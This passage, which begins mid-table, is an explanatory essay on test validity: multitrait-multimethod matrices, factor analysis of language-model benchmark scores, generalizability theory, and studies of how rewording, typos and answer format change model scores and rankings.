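| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Multiple-choice arithmetic and free-response vocabulary |

They proposed four criteria:

1. Tests of the same construct by different methods should correlate well above zero.
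2. This correlation should be higher than either test's correlations with tests that share neither its construct nor its method.
3. It should also be higher than either test's correlations with tests of other constructs by the same method.
4. The constructs should be related in the same pattern whatever the method. If arithmetic is closer to geometry than to vocabulary in multiple choice, it should be in free response too.

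Evidence is *convergent* when different measures of one construct agree (criterion 1) and *discriminant* when measures of different constructs separate (criteria 2 to 4).

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from a test of mechanical and electrical facts, with some items in words and others in pictures. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Verbal, mechanical | Verbal, electrical | Pictorial, mechanical | Pictorial, electrical |
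|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, mechanical | (0.89) | | | |
| Verbal, electrical | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Pictorial, mechanical | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Pictorial, electrical | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The verbal and pictorial tests correlate 0.61 for mechanical facts and 0.51 for electrical facts. Both values are well above zero and higher than the correlations between different subjects tested in different forms (0.45 and 0.49), so the test meets criteria 1 and 2. But it fails criterion 3, because the two subjects correlate 0.63 in words and 0.64 in pictures. A person's verbal mechanical score predicts their verbal electrical score slightly better than their pictorial mechanical score. Criterion 4 needs at least three constructs, because two constructs give only one correlation per method, which leaves no pattern to compare.

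Philip Vernon analysed scores from four multiple-choice tests that covered two subjects using different forms of item. He estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from something common to all four tests, a little over 21% from the form of the items and a little over 11% from the subject. Campbell and Fiske point out that nobody can interpret the 61%. It could reflect workshop experience that taught people both subjects, but it could also reflect skill with multiple-choice questions, or motivation.

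Campbell and Fiske (1959) found that the method of measurement usually affected scores more than the construct being measured did. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured by how readily the rats crossed an obstruction.

Discriminant evidence can also show that a test is redundant. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike studied a test of social intelligence alongside a test of mental alertness. Three parts of the social test, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated about 0.28 with each other on average, but about 0.33 with parts of the mental alertness test that used a different kind of question. The social test therefore failed criterion 2, and there was little reason to think it measured anything separate from mental alertness.

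Campbell and Fiske then rearranged Thorndike's correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the constructs and social or abstract content as the method. This arrangement gave some evidence that comprehension and vocabulary are distinct abilities. What counts as method therefore depends on what the tester wants to measure.

### Arithmetic and vocabulary

Suppose a school tests a large group of pupils in arithmetic and vocabulary, using both multiple choice and free response for each subject, and gets these results, which are invented.

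| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Vocabulary, multiple choice | Arithmetic, free response | Vocabulary, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.86) | | | |
| Vocabulary, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.92) | | |
| Arithmetic, free response | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.78) | |
| Vocabulary, free response | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.45 and the two vocabulary tests at 0.50, which is convergent evidence for both constructs. Both correlations are also higher than those between tests with nothing in common (0.25 and 0.30), so the results meet criterion 2.

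Criterion 3 fails for multiple choice, where arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate at 0.60, more strongly than scores in either subject correlate across formats. The criterion holds for free response, where the two subjects correlate at only 0.35. A school that used only multiple choice would therefore conclude that the subjects were much more closely related than would a school that used only free response.

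This is probably because something about multiple choice affects both scores. Some pupils may be better at eliminating options, or more willing to guess when they are unsure. The high reliabilities don't rule this out, because a pupil who guesses boldly this week will probably do so again next week.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The reasoning behind the matrix assumes that every score has three parts:

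score = construct part + method part + error

To turn this into a statistical model, let *a* be the strength of the construct's influence on a test and *b* the strength of the method's influence, with scores and influences all scaled to have a variance of 1. If construct influences are unrelated to method influences, and errors are unrelated to everything, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 is:

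r = a₁a₂c + b₁b₂m

Here *c* is the correlation between the two constructs, which is 1 if the tests share a construct, and *m* is the correlation between the two method influences, which is 1 if the tests share a method.

The school has six correlations but ten unknown numbers: four values of *a*, four of *b*, one correlation between the subjects and one between the methods. Very different explanations therefore fit the results perfectly. The subjects may be related (c = 0.58) and the method influences unrelated, or the subjects may be unrelated and the method influences correlated (m = 0.60), because motivated pupils try harder on every test. The table shows how much of each correlation comes from the subjects and how much from the methods.

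| Tests | Correlation | If only the subjects are related | If only the methods are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in both formats | 0.45 | 0.45 subject + 0 method | 0.15 subject + 0.30 method |
| Vocabulary in both formats | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 |
| Both subjects, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.30 | 0 + 0.60 |
| Both subjects, free response | 0.35 | 0.25 + 0.10 | 0 + 0.35 |
| Multiple-choice arithmetic, free-response vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 | 0 + 0.25 |
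| Free-response arithmetic, multiple-choice vocabulary | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0 | 0 + 0.30 |

If only the methods are related, just a third of the agreement between the arithmetic tests comes from arithmetic. Few teachers would believe that arithmetic and vocabulary are unrelated, but they would be relying on experience, not on the matrix. The methods and the subjects could also both be related, to varying degrees.

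Adding tests helps less than one might expect. Three constructs and three methods give 36 correlations and 24 unknowns, which looks like enough. But suppose every construct influence has the same strength *a*, every method influence has the same strength *b*, and all pairs of constructs and all pairs of methods are equally related. Then the 36 correlations take only three values:

same construct, different method: a² + b²m

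different construct, same method: a²c + b²

different construct, different method: a²c + b²m

There are still four unknowns but only three equations, and more tests of the same kind would not add a fourth. Real influences are never exactly equal, so software may still produce an answer, but that answer can depend on tiny differences between the correlations.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that software fitting the full model often fails to find a solution or finds an impossible one, such as a test whose error has a negative variance. This happens even with data simulated from the model itself.

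Many researchers therefore simplify the model. They may assume the methods are unrelated, leave out the influence of one method, or represent methods only as correlations between the errors. These versions are easier to estimate, but experts don't agree on which is best. In the school's case, assuming the methods are unrelated would rule out one column of the table without evidence against it.

### Going back to the criteria

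Marsh and colleagues suggest testing Campbell and Fiske's criteria directly, without first dividing every score into a construct part and a method part. They make three changes to the original procedure.

They first use several items to estimate a latent variable for each combination of construct and method, so that random error doesn't weaken the correlations. A simpler correction, dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, shows why this matters. In the mechanical and electrical example, the verbal and pictorial tests seemed to agree better about mechanical facts (0.61) than about electrical facts (0.51).

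Mechanical: 0.61 / √(0.89 × 0.82) ≈ 0.71

Electrical: 0.51 / √(0.71 × 0.67) ≈ 0.74

The difference came from the lower reliability of the electrical tests. Criterion 3 still fails after the correction, because the correlations between the two subjects rise to 0.79 in words and 0.86 in pictures.

Marsh and colleagues also test each criterion statistically. They calculate the average difference between two kinds of matrix entry and its margin of error, whereas Campbell and Fiske mostly judged matrices by inspection.

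Finally, they treat the two dimensions of the matrix equally and don't assume that either is a nuisance. Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The constructs were students' confidence in a subject, two kinds of motivation, achievement and aspirations. School subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology) took the place of methods.

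| What the two measures share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Construct only | 0.43 |
| School subject only | 0.39 |
| Neither | 0.15 |

The results easily meet criterion 2, since 0.43 is far above 0.15. They barely meet criterion 3. The difference of 0.04 is statistically clear in such a large sample, but it is small, and for mathematics it was zero.

Achievement scores in different subjects correlated between 0.68 and 0.82, so a student's biology score was a good guide to their physics score. There is therefore only weak discriminant evidence that the physics test measured knowledge of physics in particular.

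Marsh and colleagues also divide the variance by subtraction. They attribute 0.15 to differences between students that appear across all constructs and subjects, 0.43 − 0.15 = 0.28 to the constructs, 0.39 − 0.15 = 0.24 to the subjects, and the remaining 0.33 to particular combinations of construct and subject, such as confidence in mathematics. This avoids the estimation problem because it does not divide the 0.15 any further. Like Vernon's 61%, the 0.15 could come from related constructs, from something the subjects share, or from both.

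This approach suits a tester who wants to know whether two tests measure different things. It doesn't show how much of a particular pupil's score is due to the method, and Marsh and colleagues present it for use alongside the full models. In the demonstration, achievement and aspirations each had a single indicator per subject, which limited the correction for error. Survey researchers also use the matrix, treating different answer scales as the methods.

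### Multiple choice against free response

Changing the format of a test can lower everyone's score, change who does best, or both. Correlations between scores on the two formats show only changes in the test takers' relative standing. Suppose three models take a multiple-choice test and then a free-response version. If all their scores fell by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, but it would drop if the models changed rank.

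| Model | Multiple choice | Free response, if all scores fall equally | Free response, if the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 65% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 55% | 55% |

The average score falls by 15 points whether or not the models' order changes. If all scores fall equally, scores on the two formats correlate perfectly, and a buyer who wants the best model can use either test. A regulator with a pass mark of 60% can't treat the tests as interchangeable, because whether models B and C pass depends on the format. If the order changes, the correlation is −0.5, and the buyer's choice may also depend on the format.

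In 2003, Michael Rodriguez published a meta-analysis of studies comparing people's scores on multiple-choice and free-response tests. After he corrected for unreliability, the scores correlated almost perfectly when both tests used the same questions, and less closely when the questions differed, especially if the free-response test used essays. Offering options therefore seems to have little effect by itself on how people rank, and tests in different formats often disagree because their questions differ.

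The evidence on language models is more limited. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and asked models to write their own answers. Five other language models judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Among 11 models tested on both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

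Guessing could account for most of this. If models know the answers to 51% of the questions and guess blindly on the rest, their expected multiple-choice score is:

0.51 + 0.49 × 0.25 ≈ 0.63

That leaves only about 3 points of the gap for other causes, such as test-takers working backwards from the options or judges rejecting correct answers.

Guessing may also explain another of Chen's results. In free response, all 18 models failed 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, whereas in multiple choice there was no question that all of them failed. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75 to the power 18, or about 0.6%. So even when no model knows the answer to a question, at least one will almost always guess it. The count of 10 also depends on how many judges must approve an answer. It rises to 19 if all of them must and falls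 to 3 if one is enough.

Chen didn't compare how the models ranked in the two formats. The best score fell by about as much as the average, which is consistent with every model's score falling equally, but a different model may have scored best in each format.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave difficult medical cases, most with an X-ray or other image, to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Six cases appeared in both free-response and multiple-choice formats, which made 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed in one format and failed in the other. Ten of these were passes only in free response, and six were passes only in multiple choice.

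The systems passed 8 of 42 times in multiple choice and 12 of 42 in free response. The difference in totals is modest, but results on some cases changed greatly, in both directions. On a case about the neck, one system passed in multiple choice and all seven passed in free response. On a case with several leg injuries, four passed in multiple choice and two in free response. The graders' notes suggest a reason for each change. In free response, a system could pass by mentioning every reasonable treatment, which it couldn't do when it had to choose one. In the leg case, the multiple-choice options may have alerted systems to a second fracture they would otherwise have missed.

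Only two pairs passed in both formats. If results in the two formats were unrelated, we would expect about 2.3 such pairs (8 × 12 / 42) and about 15 changed verdicts. The actual results are very close to this, so on these six cases a pass in one format was almost no evidence of a pass in the other.

The format may not have caused all the changed verdicts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect is real because the confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, excludes zero. But zero is the wrong comparison, because an inconsistent system would change some verdicts even if it got the same question twice in the same format. They observed that some systems gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Because they collected only one graded response per case in each format, nobody can separate the effect of the format from this inconsistency.

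The two formats were also marked differently. A multiple-choice answer needed the right option and sound reasoning, while a free-response answer passed if acting on it would have led to acceptable care. Asking each question five times in each format and marking all the answers to the same standard would show how many verdicts change because of the format alone.

### Do AI benchmarks measure different capabilities?

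Discriminant evidence is especially hard to find for language models because Desai and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks for different capabilities often correlate as strongly as scores on benchmarks for the same capability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that we have little reason to speak of a separate mathematical capability if scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on geography trivia.

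*Factor analysis* is the usual way to study such patterns. It explains many scores with a few latent variables, called factors:

score on a benchmark = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + … + error

The researcher estimates the weights from the correlations. If mathematics benchmarks have large weights on one factor and reading benchmarks on another, that is some evidence of two capabilities. If every benchmark has a large weight on the same factor, the result looks like one general ability.

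Kearns describes two earlier studies that found such a general pattern. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors. The largest, which they called comprehension, correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models. They tried to divide benchmarks according to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben uses as an example, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

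Larger models do better on most tasks, in a fairly predictable way described by *scaling laws*, so the general factor may be little more than a measure of size. Similarly, if a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15, older children would do better at both reading and arithmetic, and the two scores would correlate even if the skills had nothing else in common.

### Adding size to the model

Kearns includes size in the factor model as a cause of the capabilities:

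capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The capabilities then produce the benchmark scores, with an error term for each benchmark to allow for quirks such as an awkward output format. Scaling laws usually predict scores directly from model size, and ordinary factor analysis leaves size out.

Kearns also replaces the usual straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, because a score can't go above 100% and guessing keeps it from falling to zero. In practice this means transforming each score before the analysis. Ignoring constants for each benchmark, and writing *g* for the score expected from guessing, the formula is:

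transformed score = log[(score − g) / (1 − score)]

On a task with two options, a score of 0.75 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 3.9. The step from 0.95 to 0.99 is therefore almost as large on the new scale as the step from 0.75 to 0.95.

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and the rules of sport. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the correlation fell to 0.48. If size were the only thing the tasks had in common, it should have fallen to about zero. Part of the remaining correlation may still come from scale, because parameter count doesn't capture the amount of training text.

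The next table shows how much of the variance shared between tasks each factor explains.

| Model | Largest factor | Next factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72% | 16% | Not among the reported figures |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns's full model removes a dominant factor, which Kearns presents as standing for size. The table suggests that the curve removed it, since the factors are almost the same whether or not the model includes size. One plausible reason is that a straight line misrepresents the scores of models that are guessing or close to full marks, and the analysis spreads this misfit across all the tasks.

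Size explained about 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, so more than half came from something else. Including size improved the two statistics Kearns used to weigh fit against complexity, which shows that size helps to account for the scores, but the curved model without size did slightly better on the measures of fit alone.

### Predicting a task the model hasn't seen

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a new task. He left out each task in turn and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to work out how those scores depended on the capabilities, and predicted the top 20%.

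He compared this with a method by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, who also summarise benchmark scores as a few capabilities but do not separately account for errors in individual benchmarks. A third method used only the number of parameters.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% of scores |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 |
| Number of parameters only | 3.56 |

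Kearns's model had lower error than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from one task, working out when someone could have gone somewhere. So there is little evidence that allowing for errors in individual benchmarks improves prediction.

Both methods use scores on other tasks to predict scores on a new task, and both predict far better than the number of parameters does. This is hard to explain if the factors only measure the number of parameters.

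However, the 4,395 models are a poor substitute for 4,395 people, because many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 to 591 partly to remove such duplicates, while Kearns removed only models with incomplete results. Closely related models tend to have similar scores on everything, so a popular family of models can strongly influence the factors. The leaderboard also covered only open models and stopped taking entries in March 2025, before many current reasoning models existed.

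### Which differences to remove

Removing the effect of size can make it easier to see whether capabilities are distinct. Suppose two arithmetic benchmarks correlate 0.80 across models, an arithmetic benchmark and a vocabulary benchmark correlate 0.64, and each of them correlates 0.70 with the logarithm of size. The correlations among models of the same size would be roughly:

Two arithmetic benchmarks: (0.80 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.61

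Arithmetic and vocabulary: (0.64 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.29

The benchmarks looked similar before the correction, but now the arithmetic pair clearly has something of its own in common.

Correcting for model size would be a mistake if the question were how well a particular model can do arithmetic. A ten-year-old reads better than a five-year-old partly because of age. Similarly, a large model may get more sums right because its size has made it better at arithmetic, and the correction would then hide a real difference in ability.

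The shared test format, as well as model size, could make all the scores rise together. The leaderboard presented all 19 of Kearns's tasks as multiple choice and took the letter to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the data cover many constructs but only one method. Skill at matching answers to letters would help on every task, and it would count as part of the capabilities in Kearns's statistical model, because the error terms cover only what is peculiar to one task. Lee and colleagues' comparison of the lettered and likelihood formats makes this a serious possibility.

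A better study would include models of different sizes from many separate families, and give every model each task in both multiple-choice and free-response form, with several wordings. If, among models of similar size, scores on two logic tasks in different formats still correlated more strongly than scores on a logic task and a sarcasm task in the same format, that would be much better evidence that logic is a separate capability.

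## How far a score carries over to untested forms

A teacher who has tested percentages with symbols, shopping problems and bar charts may also want to know how a pupil would do with a pie chart or a restaurant bill. An evaluator who has tried three prompts on a language model has the same problem on a larger scale, since users will word their questions in thousands of other ways. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats the forms on a test as a sample of the forms the tester would have accepted. It offers a way to estimate how much scores would differ with another sample.

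### Dividing up the error

Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source. If several AI systems take a test with several forms, and each form has its own items, one system's score on one item is:

score = average + system + form + system by form + item + residual

The system part is how much better this system is than the others across all the acceptable forms. The form part is how easy the form is for all systems, and the item part is how easy the item is for them. The system-by-form part is how much better this system does on this form than we would expect from its general level and the form's easiness. The residual is whatever remains, such as luck or a system's trouble with a particular item.

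Each part has a variance, called a *variance component*. A tester who wants to rank the systems can combine three of the components into a coefficient between 0 and 1, which is the counterpart of reliability:

coefficient = V(system) / [V(system) + V(system by form)/forms + V(residual)/total items]

Suppose items are marked out of 100 and the three components are 25, 20 and 400. The systems' general levels then have a standard deviation of 5 points.

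One form with 100 items: 25 / (25 + 20 + 4) ≈ 0.51

One form with 1,000 items: 25 / (25 + 20 + 0.4) ≈ 0.55

Five forms with 20 items each: 25 / (25 + 4 + 4) ≈ 0.76

Using ten times as many items in one form hardly helps, because only adding forms can shrink the 20. Even with unlimited items, a test in one form can't get above 25/45, or 0.56. Spreading the original 100 items over five forms does much better with no extra queries.

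In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found a similar ceiling in real data, using 350,000 judgments in which the language model marking the answers varied instead of the form of the task. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the ceiling for a single judge was about 0.80 when the acceptable judges were six current models. It fell to 0.60 when Anand also accepted three others, one of them deliberately weak. Adding more questions could not raise either figure.

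Giving each form its own items is efficient, but it makes a gap between two forms hard to explain, because the items differ as well. To study the forms themselves, a tester has to put the same tasks into all of them, and this has a cost. Say that 300 of the 400 comes from tasks that happen to suit one system or another in any form. If the same 20 tasks appear in all five forms, that part is divided by only 20:

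25 / (25 + 20/5 + 300/20 + 100/100) = 25/45 ≈ 0.56

### Errors that reorder and errors that shift everyone

The coefficient excludes the form part because a form that lowers every system's score by 10 points doesn't change their ranking, though it can change which systems reach a pass mark. *Relative error* includes only the parts that change how systems compare with one another, and *absolute error* adds the parts that raise or lower every system's score.

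*Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) illustrates the difference with invented times for five soldiers who load, unjam and unload a revolver. Four judges time each soldier on two occasions and at two test stations. The largest variance components are listed below, with a smaller one for comparison.

| Source | Variance component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
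| Soldier | 14.10 | The difference the army wants to measure |
| Task | 20.00 | Shifts everyone, because one task has fewer steps |
| Occasion | 7.40 | Shifts everyone |
| Soldier by occasion | 9.55 | Reorders soldiers |
| Soldier by judge | 8.75 | Reorders soldiers |
| Soldier by task | 0.00 | Would reorder soldiers, but is absent here |

With one task, one judge and one occasion, the components that change how soldiers rank add up to 20.30, and those that raise or lower every soldier's score equally add another 34.30.

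To rank soldiers: 14.10 / (14.10 + 20.30) ≈ 0.41

To compare them with a fixed time limit: 14.10 / (14.10 + 54.60) ≈ 0.21

Someone who checked only whether the three tasks agreed would have been much more optimistic. The soldiers who were fast on one task were fast on the others, and Shavelson gives a reliability of 0.99 for a single task. That figure doesn't help predict the times another judge would record.

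Repeating a prompt can mislead an evaluator in the same way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated language models marking 120 requests written by learners of English. When one model marked the same requests five times with the same prompt, its marks agreed at about 0.93. But the coefficient for a single mark was 0.74 once other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models gave 0.88.

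### Which forms are acceptable

The tester first has to decide which forms to generalise to. Generalizability theory calls these conditions the *universe of admissible observations*, and it has no rule for choosing them. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, shows how much the choice matters using two investigators who have the same data on people's writing. Each plans to use three essay questions and two markers. Smith treats the questions as a sample of the many she might have set, and gets a coefficient of 0.74. Jones would use the same three questions every time, and gets 0.88. The tests are equally good, but Jones gets a higher coefficient because his claim covers only those three questions, so he can't say how anyone would do on a fourth.

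In the percentage example, bar charts belong in the universe only if the construct includes interpreting charts. The variance components can show that results differ between charts and symbols, but not which construct the teacher means to measure.

Even small rewordings require a judgment about whether the task is still the same. *AlienBench* (2026) tests the novelty of models' descriptions of an alien creature, and compares its usual prompt with five handwritten alternatives. One leaves out the instruction to imagine the creature, and another says that the creature "evolved" on its planet. A reader might see the "evolved" version as the same request or as a hint to think about biology. Kishore would fix the task first, vary only features that are irrelevant to it, and have two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Scores look less general than they are if the rewordings change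 the task, and more general if the rewordings are nearly identical.

A common automatic check on whether a rewording keeps the original meaning is to score how similar the two sentences are, but this isn't reliable. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. They instead kept a reworded medical question only if a program classified the original and the new version as each implying the other. A language model then reviewed the remaining questions, and a clinician audited them.

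### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) is the most detailed recent study of such changes. It altered questions from established benchmarks in four ways and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models on them. It introduced typos or removed spaces, padded the prompt with blank spaces or quotation marks, added context such as an emotional phrase, or had GPT-4o reword the question.

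For each model, they divided the variance in right and wrong answers into an item part and a prompt part. If *p* is the share of an item's versions that the model gets right, then:

total variance = variance of p between items + average of p(1 − p)

The second term is the prompt part. It is zero if the model gets each item either right in every version or wrong in every version, and largest if it gets half the versions of every item right. For example, if a model gets two of four items right in every version, one wrong in every version, and one right in half of its versions, the total variance is 0.234 and the prompt part is 0.0625, or 27% of the total.

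Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt part was about half of the total for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. If the model in the example learned to answer the item it always got wrong, the prompt part would still be 0.0625, but the total would fall to 0.109 and the share would rise to 57%, even though the model's answers would be no more changeable than before. A high share can therefore mean that a model's answers change easily with the wording, or just that most items are easy for it. The researchers give the second explanation for two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, where the prompt part exceeded half of the total.

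The split covers only one model at a time, so it also doesn't show whether a different prompt would change which model comes first. Answering that requires the system-by-form component.

The researchers counted a change as preserving meaning if the right answer stayed the same and no information needed to reach it was lost. They checked the four riskiest changes to words most closely. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and found only five failures, such as a change that broke up "greater than". Three experts also labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. The 6% disagreement rate is far higher than the 0.2% of questions that GPT-5 rejected, so the true share of spoiled questions could be several per cent.

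The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the change of its type that lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
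| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Rewording the questions barely lowered scores, except for GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase by a language model may even make a question easier, because it standardises the language. Typos lowered every model's score, but there were many of them, since the program by default gave each word a 50% chance of getting one. Someone studying hurried users on phones might accept a milder version of this as a form of the same question, but someone testing whether a model understands chemistry probably wouldn't.

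Errors caused by padding are harder to excuse, because five quotation marks before and after a question would hardly trouble a human reader. The small Llama model lost over a fifth of the available marks with the worst kind of padding.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two models with nearly equal scores swapped places. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of about 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples, so the order changed only slightly. Padding with quotation marks or new lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, so the order changed substantially.

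*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* seems to contradict this. It reports that the ranking of 34 models mostly stayed the same when questions were paraphrased, even though accuracy fell. The kind of change explains part of the difference, and the choice of models may explain more. If models range from very weak to very strong, V(system) is large and no wording will put the weakest first. Among models of similar ability, V(system) might be 4 instead of 25, and the test with five forms of 20 items would have a coefficient of 4 / (4 + 4 + 4), or 0.33, instead of 0.76. This lower coefficient matters because people are mostly interested in the closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard.

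*Brittlebench* ran each version of an item only once, so it couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs, and it treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound. It also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and the model might have coped better with more. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss from damaged words only from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Both commercial models date from 2025, and later ones may be less sensitive to changes in form.

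### Right in every wording

A simple measure of consistency is the share of tasks that a system gets right in every form. Thomas and Thomas used it for *FormInv*, in which models judge whether mathematical statements are true. They reworded each of 50 theorems in up to eight ways and counted how many theorems a model accepted in all versions. Nine models scored between 50% and 82%.

The low end sounds alarming, but much of it is arithmetic. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its errors fall independently on different wordings. The chance that it gets all six wordings of a theorem right is:

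0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

A model with fairly good accuracy would look inconsistent on nearly half the theorems even if wording had no systematic effect on its performance. The results for the two extreme models in *FormInv* fit this pattern fairly well.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected share right in all six wordings if errors are independent | Observed share right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% |
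| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 80% | 82% |

A 10-point gap in accuracy leads to an expected gap of 40 points in consistency, and the observed gap was 32. Thomas and Thomas checked this by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among all the items, and they also concluded that most of the spread in consistency between models followed from their differences in accuracy.

In the same exercise, the observed rates averaged about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones, which means that errors clustered on particular theorems. At 90% accuracy, the rate at which a model gets a theorem right in all six wordings could be anywhere from 40%, if no theorem has more than one error, to 90%, if every error falls on a theorem that the model gets wrong in all six. A high rate for a given accuracy suggests that the model either knows a theorem or doesn't, regardless of wording.

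To allow for difficulty, Thomas and Thomas also looked separately at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. The arithmetic objection still partly applies, although they say it no longer does, because the rate counts a theorem as failed if the model gets any one of several rewordings wrong. A model with a 5% chance of getting each of six rewordings wrong would fail on 26% of theorems. The average share of rewordings that a model gets wrong would be easier to compare between tests with different numbers of forms.

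The failures seem to be stable, which *Brittlebench* couldn't establish about the failures it found. When the researchers asked Haiku each question eight times, it failed at least one rewording fairly reliably for 35.4% of the theorems it knew. Including erratic failures raised this to 37.5%. Rewording made Haiku abandon true theorems more often than it made it accept false ones.

Some of the recorded failures came from faulty test items. In one category, 7 of the 15 rewordings that the researchers audited had changed the meaning. GPT-4o had written the rewordings, and it tended to insert "if and only if" into theorems that hold in only one direction. A model that correctly rejected the altered theorem was marked wrong. Removing these items cut the failure rate in that category from 22% to about 11%. Elsewhere, GPT-4o dropped a condition that a theorem needed, or turned "0 divides n" into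 a division by zero.

Rewordings that preserve meaning can still favour one model over another. When a comparison was reversed (√x ≥ 0 became 0 ≤ √x, for example), Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never failed. When a term was replaced with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet 6%. The smallest categories had only about 25 items, so these differences come from a few answers. Still, a benchmark made up mostly of reversed comparisons would have favoured GPT-4o.

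### Studies that found little effect

Several other studies suggest that wording matters less than this implies. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants with a long-term memory bring up facts about the user where they don't belong. When the researchers paraphrased 50 of their questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate went from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. The researchers conclude that the failures are largely robust to wording.

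That is reasonable, but a change of 8 points is only four questions out of 50, so a check of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. The totals also don't show changes that cancel out. A model that failed 18 of the original questions and 17 of the paraphrases may have failed mostly the same questions or quite different ones.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Flaw or Artifact?* that total scores and single answers can behave differently. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and argue that rigid scoring causes much of the models' apparent sensitivity to the template. On one science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points when the researchers scored it from the probabilities of the answer options, but half a point when another language model judged its written answers. The same change in scoring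 raised the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

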